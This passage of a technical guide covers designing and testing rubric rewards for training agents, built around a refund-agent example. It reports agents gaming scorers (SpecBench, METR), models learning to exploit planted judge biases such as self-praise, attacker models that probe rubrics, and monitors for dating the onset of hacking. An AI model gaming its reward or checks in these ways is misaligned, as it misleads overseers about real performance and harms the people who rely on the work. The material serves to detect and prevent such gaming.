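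Coding agents that have finished training also find ways to raise a score without improving the work. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that the measured score improved without a real gain in 73.8 per cent of evaluations on Kernel-Bench and 46.8 per cent on ALE-Bench, two sets of coding tasks. On Kernel-Bench, this happened most often with Claude Opus 4.5. It happened least often with GPT-5.1-Codex, but that model had the largest average gap between measured and real gains. These figures come from models repeatedly trying to improve a score, so they do not measure the effect of training on a rubric. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, also reported in 2026 that some agents gamed their scorers or investigated how the scorers worked.

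Process scores don't always mislead. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), a report on a small model for agent tasks, combined a reward for the outcome with rubrics for individual actions, such as whether tool calls were accurate and whether a turn produced useful information. Action errors fell by about 20 per cent during training, and the overall task score rose from 66.0 to a peak of 71.0. The coding rubrics of Yao and colleagues, whose weights were fitted to test results, are another example. In both cases, the rewards were closely tied to success.

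Other researchers have limited what an agent can gain from the process:

- *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), which trains agents to operate desktop programs, gives each type of tool bonus only once per attempt, so repeated calls earn nothing more.
- *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) uses process scores only to rank failed attempts, on the grounds that successful ones already meet the whole rubric.
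- *MUA-RL* (2025) drops process rewards and gives 1 only if the agent completes the task according to its instructions, which leaves no reward for formatting or tool calls to exploit.
- *DR Tulu* (2025), a research agent, uses rubrics that change during training because fixed ones can't adapt to new behaviour. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, explains that new negative rules target each form of hacking as it appears.

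Ranking only failed attempts would not work for the refund agent without changes. Trajectory C paid the right amount but skipped the identity check, so an attempt can reach the right outcome without meeting the whole rubric. The gate has to apply before the code decides which attempts succeeded. *MUA-RL*'s single reward avoids this problem if the instructions include the identity rule and the reward check enforces it, but it doesn't distinguish between failed attempts.

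How well the single-answer findings apply to agents depends on which part of the reward fails. Judge errors should be a smaller problem where code can check the tool log or the final state of an account. They may be a larger problem where a judge must read a hundred steps, because it can overlook a brief violation or rely on the agent's own summary. Compensation clearly occurs in agents, but the agent evidence doesn't show whether conjunctive groups would help as they did in medicine.

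Incomplete rubrics are probably more dangerous for agents than for models that write single answers. A judge reading a bad answer can see the fault even if no criterion covers it. But an agent can also change records, contact people and take up a customer's time, and some of those effects may never appear in the trajectory. If the refund agent closes a complaint to finish sooner, the log may show only a successful tool call, and the shop would learn of the damage when the customer wrote again.

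## Testing the reward before and during training

Scoring a few dozen attempts by hand before training will reveal several of these faults. Others appear only during training, so the designer has to decide in advance what to log.

### Stating the trades in numbers of customers

The first step is to turn the weights into trades that the shop's staff can judge. Fractions of a score mean little to them, so the trades should be in numbers of customers. With an outcome weight of 0.5, one more wrong refund in every five cases lowers the average reward by 0.1. Any one of these changes makes up for that loss:

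- the agent stops repeating lookups altogether (economy rises from 0 to 1);
- its messages go from half good to fully good (message rises from 0.5 to 1);
- it starts logging its refunds, having never done so (procedure rises from 0.5 to 1).

Hardly any shop would accept the first trade, so it is better to set the weight by asking the staff what trade they would accept. If they would tolerate at most one more wrong refund in every 50 in return for perfect economy, the economy weight should be one fiftieth of the outcome weight, or 0.01. This is also well below the break-even weight for the six extra lookups. At this weight, economy mainly separates attempts that are otherwise equal.

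### Ranking hand-made trajectories

The second step is to write a handful of trajectories, have the staff rank them, and compare their order with the order of the rewards. The list should include cheap ways to avoid the work as well as a failure that looks good. With the original weights and a floor of zero, the refund agent's list might look like this:

| Trajectory | Staff's rank | Reward |
|---|---|---|
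| A: correct and clumsy | 1 | 0.85 |
| D: immediate hand-off | 2 | 0.4 |
| Finds the order, then stops without a message | 3 | 0.3 |
| Does nothing | 4 | 0.3 |
| B: polished, wrong outcome | 5 | 0.5 |
| C: correct, no identity check | 6 | 0 |

The two orders agree on 11 of the 15 pairs. One pair is tied, and in the other three, B, the wrong refund, scores too high. Subtracting 0.3 for a wrong payment would lower B's score to 0.2 and correct all three. The lowest score without a violation would then be −0.3, so the gates' floor would have to be lower than that, for example −0.5.

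This test has revealed serious errors in published reward functions. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, compared a drive that crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. Of the nine reward functions for which they could estimate both scores, seven scored the crash higher.

They also tested how much risk each reward accepts. Take a bad outcome $A$, a safe one $B$ and a good one $C$, with total rewards $G(A)<G(B)<G(C)$. The reward is indifferent between the safe outcome and a gamble when the chance of the good outcome is

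$$p=\frac{G(B)-G(A)}{G(C)-G(A)}.$$

None of the nine rewards required driving as safely as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, and even the most cautious one would have approved a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard.)

For the refund agent, the safe choice is to hand off, which scores 0.4. Issuing a refund is the gamble, scoring 0.85 if the refund is correct and now 0.2 if it is wrong. The formula gives $p=0.31$, so the reward can favour issuing a refund that is probably wrong. If the staff would rather take over unless the agent is right at least four times in five, the penalty for a wrong payment has to be 1.9 instead of 0.3, with an even lower floor for the gates. With that penalty, an untrained agent would hand off everything. Knox and colleagues discuss the same problem in cars that learn to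 stay parked, and suggest starting with a better policy or raising the penalty gradually to its proper value during training.

At least two employees should rank the list independently, because a pair on which they disagree provides little evidence about the reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how closely the preferences implied by a reward match a person's, but warns that the result can mislead the designer if the person's stated preferences differ from what they really believe.

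### Redrawing the weights

The staff's answers are rough, so each weight is known only within a range. The third step finds out which rankings depend on the exact values. It multiplies each weight by a random number between 0.5 and 1.5, rescores a pair of trajectories, and repeats this many times:

```python
def share_correct(better, worse, weights, draws=10_000):
    correct = 0
    for _ in range(draws):
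        w = [x * random.uniform(0.5, 1.5) for x in weights]
        correct += dot(w, better) > dot(w, worse)
    return correct / draws
```

The new weights don't add up to 1, but dividing both scores by the sum of the weights would not change their order. The code does have to divide if the reward contains fixed penalties. The results below use the original weights and no penalty for wrong payments.

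| The staff prefer | to | Lead with the written weights | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and clumsy | B: polished, wrong outcome | +0.35 | 100% |
| Clear message, six extra lookups | Muddled message, no extra lookups | +0.04 | 87% |
| Muddled message | Refund missing from the log | 0 | 50% |
| A: correct and clumsy | C, with the gates removed | −0.05 | 14% |
| D: immediate hand-off | B: polished, wrong outcome | −0.10 | 0% |

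The first ranking does not depend on the exact weights. The next two do, so they are worth discussing again with the staff. The last ranking requires the penalty for wrong payments. In the fourth row, the gate gives the right order in every draw, so the designer does not need to keep adjusting the procedure weight.

A sweep covers only the trajectories on the list. It also says nothing about how strongly each dimension will pull on the policy.

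### Measuring the gates

Next, the designer measures how often each gate misses a violation and how often it fires on a sound attempt. Real violations may be rare, but the designer can easily create artificial ones by editing records of sound attempts. For the identity gate, the designer can delete the check, move it to just after the account opens, or have it verify a different customer. For the approval gate, the test set should include a request that was still pending when the payment was made and an approval for less than the amount paid. The set should also include sound but unusual attempts, such as one where the customer fails the first identity check and passes the second.

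Small test sets can give false confidence. If a gate catches all of 30 planted violations, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10 per cent, because a gate that bad would pass the test one time in 20. Showing that the false alarm rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 sound attempts with no false alarms. A gate that runs at every step must meet a stricter requirement, since its errors add up over a long attempt.

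### Attacking the rubric

The list of hand-made trajectories contains only the tricks that somebody thought of. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, use language models to look for others before training starts. Their system, RubricArmor, works in rounds:

1. An attacker model writes a response that should pass every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. The judge scores it. If it gets full marks, a separate quality judge decides whether the defect is real and serious.
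3. A repair model revises the rubric so that the response loses marks.
4. A reviewer model checks that the new criteria catch the defect and that the other valid criteria survive.

The process ends after seven rounds, or after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision. In one example, a rubric checked only whether the response named the capital of France, so a response that named Paris but placed it in Asia got full marks until the repair added a check of the city's location.

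The researchers tested how accurately the rubrics identified the known better answer in nine sets of answer pairs. Accuracy was 70.1 per cent for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question, 74.0 per cent for the best rival method and 77.1 per cent for RubricArmor. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7 per cent when the attacker only described possible defects and wrote no response, and to 72.8 per cent when it wrote passing responses without deliberate defects. The benefit therefore came from concrete bad responses rather than longer rubrics, since the average number of criteria on one test suite rose only from 4.4 to 4.7.

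In training, the gains over the best rival were smaller. The researchers trained three models with GRPO on 2,000 chat requests. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the smallest model's length-corrected win rate was 15.6 per cent before training, 22.8 with the best rival's rubrics and 24.3 with RubricArmor's. For the most capable model, the figures were 40.0, 42.2 and 42.4. All criteria had equal weights, there were no gates, and each task required only a single answer. The quality judge can also make mistakes, and the repair then adds a bad criterion.

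A model attacking the refund agent's reward should act in the simulated shop, because a model that only writes a log can invent tool results that could never occur. The attacker would be instructed to earn full marks in a way the shop would hate. It might ask the customer for everything the records already contain, promise the refund for tomorrow, or close an open complaint along the way.

### What to log during training

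Most faults don't show up in the total reward, so the log should contain each dimension's average and spread, how often each gate fires, the share of groups with identical rewards, attempt lengths, and the rates of refusals and hand-offs. It should also contain scores from a held-out judge, preferably from a different model family, on a fixed set of cases.

| Pattern | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Message and economy rise, outcome stays flat | Easy dimensions dominate the update |
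| Training judge's scores rise, held-out judge's fall on the same rubric | The training judge gives undeserved credit |
| Both judges' scores rise, but people prefer the older model's work | The rubric lacks a criterion |
| A gate fires less often, hand-offs increase | The agent avoids the gate by not working |
| A gate stops firing, but spot checks find violations | The gate misses a new form of the violation |
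| Most gated attempts in a spot check are sound | False alarms |
| More groups have identical rewards, all zero | The tasks are too hard or the gates too many |
| More groups have identical rewards, all high | The agent has mastered the tasks, or all its attempts use the same trick |
| Attempts grow longer as the reward rises, outcome stays flat | Repeated steps or extra text earn credit |

A reward that teaches nothing is as much of a concern as one that the agent games. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined rewards from two automatic design methods on 20 tasks for robot hands. With one method, 21.2 per cent of the rewards left both reward and success near zero, and 10.4 per cent led to high rewards for failed tasks. The other method's figures were 12.6 and 4.7 per cent. (The paper proposes a rival method.)

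Gates make average scores harder to interpret. Hugging Face's `Sequential` container stops at the first failed gate, so the log has no dimension scores for attempts that failed. As the agent learns to pass the gates, attempts on harder cases may start to count and lower the average outcome score, even though the agent has not become worse. Scoring a random sample of the attempts that failed a gate on every dimension shows whether this has happened.

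Small changes in the held-out score may be chance. If the judge passes about 80 per cent of 200 attempts, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points, so a single drop of 3 points is no reason to stop a run, though a steady decline over several checkpoints is.

### Planting a fault to test the monitoring

In an ordinary run, nobody knows exactly when hacking began, so it is hard to tell whether the monitoring works. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by planting the fault themselves. In their environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the answer against the rubric, and a second checks for an irrelevant feature. The training reward is

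$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main experiments. The researchers record the two parts separately, so they can see when the model starts to collect the bonus without improving its answers. They date the onset to the step at which the gap between the two rewards and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature have both passed set thresholds.

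They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions from HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. Each run gave a bonus for one of four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, or a fixed format. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. The last column gives the estimates from the best automatic detector.

| Training data | Planted feature | Onset (step) | Estimate |
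|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 68 | 75 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 86 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 132 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 301 | 383 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 454 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 482 |

The model never exploited blessings on VerInstruct or the fixed format on HealthBench, possibly because it so rarely produced them there.

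The onset depended on how often the feature already appeared in good answers. For the first 60 steps, the researchers measured the ratio of the odds of finding the feature in answers that did the task well to the odds of finding it in answers that did not. The ratio was about 1 in the three earliest cases and just over 0.5 in the two self-praise runs. Training reinforces a feature along with the good work it accompanies, and the model soon produces it more often. If nearly every successful message from the refund agent contains a standard apology, for example, that habit deserves attention from the start.

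Once the model had found a feature, its use of that feature usually rose by at least 40 per cent within 100 steps. Its use of the fixed format rose more slowly. The untrained model produced that format only 66 per cent of the time when asked, compared with at least 95 per cent for the other features.

The damage was clear on tests close to the training task but could go undetected on a general test. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. On Arena-Hard, a general chat test, the VerInstruct model that learned self-praise scored 10.5, while the model trained without a bias scored 8.5. The held-out evaluation of the refund agent should therefore consist of refund cases.

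The best detector was an agent that saw the prompts, answers, total scores and rubrics, but not the two parts of the reward. It compared early answers with late ones, proposed a shortcut, counted how often it occurred and narrowed down when it began. Its estimates of the starting step were off by a total of 120 steps over the six runs, 82 of them in the slow-spreading format run. General coding agents based on four different models had total errors of 198 to 420 steps. Two monitors that read each step separately missed three of the six cases, and access to the scores did not help them. A person who reads the logs should also compare answers from different stages.

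All six logs contained hacking, so this comparison does not measure false alarms. The detector also used late answers to date the onset, so it is unclear how soon it would detect hacking in a live run. A team could still use the idea as a drill by adding a secret bonus for one harmless phrase to a short training run and checking whether the people who watch the logs notice.

### Choosing the repair

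When a fault appears, the designer first has to find out whether the reward causes it. Knox and colleagues recommend scoring the bad trajectory and a copy changed only enough to remove the fault. This is the edit test for ProRubric in reverse. If the bad version scores higher, the reward encourages the fault. If it scores lower but the fault persists, the groups may contain too few good attempts to learn from, and a new criterion will not help.

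One agent asks the customer for order details instead of looking them up. In the corrected copy, where it makes three lookups, the reward is 0.03 lower, so the reward encourages the questions. The rubric has no criterion for needless questions, so there is no weight to raise. A gate would be too strict, because the shop prefers a refund with needless questions to no refund. The right repair is to add a criterion such as "asks for nothing that the records contain", weighted heavily enough to outweigh the penalty for the lookups.

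The designer should change a weight when the rubric measures a quality correctly but the trade-off against other qualities is wrong, and add a gate only for a fault that meets the three conditions for gates. If the judge is at fault, its instructions or the check need fixing. After any change, the designer should rerun the whole list of ranked trajectories, because a fix can easily reverse a pair that was previously in the right order.

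*CARE* automates the choice between a criterion and a gate. At every training step, a judge compares the highest-scoring response to each prompt with a reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance. If the response passes a criterion only by a trick, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a veto against the trick. Otherwise, it turns the most important difference between the two answers into a sharper criterion. In one case, the user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the model returned Python code, which passed the criterion "is a script", so the judge added a veto that requires a broadcast script.

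The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 9,000 prompts and tested it on InfoBench, a set of detailed instructions, and Arena-Hard 2.0, with a correction for style:

| Reward | InfoBench | Arena-Hard 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 81.2 | 1.9 |
| Repairs with vetoes | 82.9 | 9.3 |
| Repairs, new constraints averaged in | 80.8 | 5.1 |
| Repairs with vetoes, no reference answer | 77.4 | 5.7 |
| Sharper criteria only | 81.1 | 10.2 |
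| Full method | 83.9 | 11.8 |

The vetoes worked better than the same kind of constraint included in the average, but they helped only when the judge placed them well. When the judge could see the reference answer, two stronger models both agreed with 95.2 per cent of its decisions about hacking, and people who checked 200 cases agreed with 99.1 per cent. Without the reference answer, agreement was 65.3 per cent for the models and 67.1 per cent for the people, and the added vetoes brought the InfoBench score below that of the fixed rubric.

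In three training runs with different random seeds, the model trained with the full method won 24 per cent of comparisons against the reference answers at step 100 and 45 per cent at step 300. With the fixed rubric, the win rate peaked at around step 100 and then declined. The full method made each training step 41 per cent slower.

Each of these tasks called for a single answer, and each veto applied to only one prompt. A new gate for the refund agent would apply to every case, so a mistake in it would do far more harm. Past cases that staff handled well can replace the reference answers, and staff should test each gate on them before approving it.

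### Changing the reward during a run or starting again

Fixing the rubric in the middle of a run preserves the training so far but makes the reward curve hard to interpret. In the *CARE* experiments, the reward sometimes dropped when training reached prompts whose criteria had become stricter, even though the model's answers kept improving. Rescoring a fixed set of attempts with each version of the rubric separates the effect of the rubric change from changes in the model.

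Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AMARIS*, tested whether it is enough to start again with the repaired rubric. In their system, language models write a diagnosis of each attempt, summarise the diagnoses at every step, and look up earlier edits before they change the criteria or weights. Afterwards, the researchers trained a fresh model with the final rubric frozen:

| Rubric | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench |
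|---|---|---|
| Original, frozen | 38.9 | 33.7 |
| Adapted without records of earlier steps | 39.1 | 33.9 |
| Final, frozen from the start | 40.9 | 35.5 |
| Adapted with those records | 41.2 | 35.5 |

The frozen final rubric kept nearly all of the improvement, so a designer can repair the rubric in a pilot run and then train from the beginning with the repaired rubric. But in Fan and Yoon's experiment, the final rubric did worse than the original, perhaps because it suited the errors of a nearly trained model. The designer should therefore repeat the ranking test on the final rubric, using attempts by an untrained model and the shop's own weights.

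### Tuning until one run looks right

A tempting alternative to these tests is to train an agent, look at the result, adjust the weights and repeat until a run looks good. Knox and colleagues found this practice in autonomous driving. They obtained accounts of how the rewards in eight papers were designed, and in every case the researchers had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the algorithm learned satisfactory behaviour.

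Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested whether reward functions that work well in one training setup also work well in others. The agent's task was to stay fed as much of the time as possible on a small grid, with food and water in different corners. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. They trained agents with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how much time the agents spent fed. Changing the learning rate, the algorithm or the discount factor produced largely unrelated rankings, and some rewards that worked very well in one setting did badly in another.

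In the same study, 30 experts chose an algorithm, its settings and a reward for this task. Of them, 68 per cent produced a reward that was overfit to their choice of algorithm or settings. In 53 per cent of cases, the behaviour that maximised the reward wasn't what the expert wanted. The experts tended to rate how good each situation was, although the algorithm adds up the rewards over time.

These experiments used simple agents and a task with a known measure of success. Rubric training has even more settings to overfit to, including the judge, the group size and the length of the run. Random variation alone can make one set of weights look better. Suppose ten sets are equally good, and scores vary by chance between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the ten runs will on average score about 3 points above the true value, which is as large as many of the gains reported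 in papers on rubric rewards.

Observed behaviour can still be a good reason to change a reward. Knox and colleagues accept such changes if the behaviour taught the designer something about what the task requires, or if the changes affect only a separate shaping reward. The needless questions to customers meet the first condition because they revealed a drawback that nobody had written down. Raising the message weight from 0.2 to 0.23 because the last run looked better does not meet that condition.

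The shop should therefore choose its final measure before the first run, such as the share of held-out cases that staff would approve unchanged. It should keep those cases out of all tuning. The reward can't serve as this measure because it changes with the weights. When a new set of weights seems better, the designer should train with both the old and new weights on several random seeds, then repeat the comparison with a different group size or base model. If the advantage disappears, the earlier run was lucky or the new weights suited only its settings.
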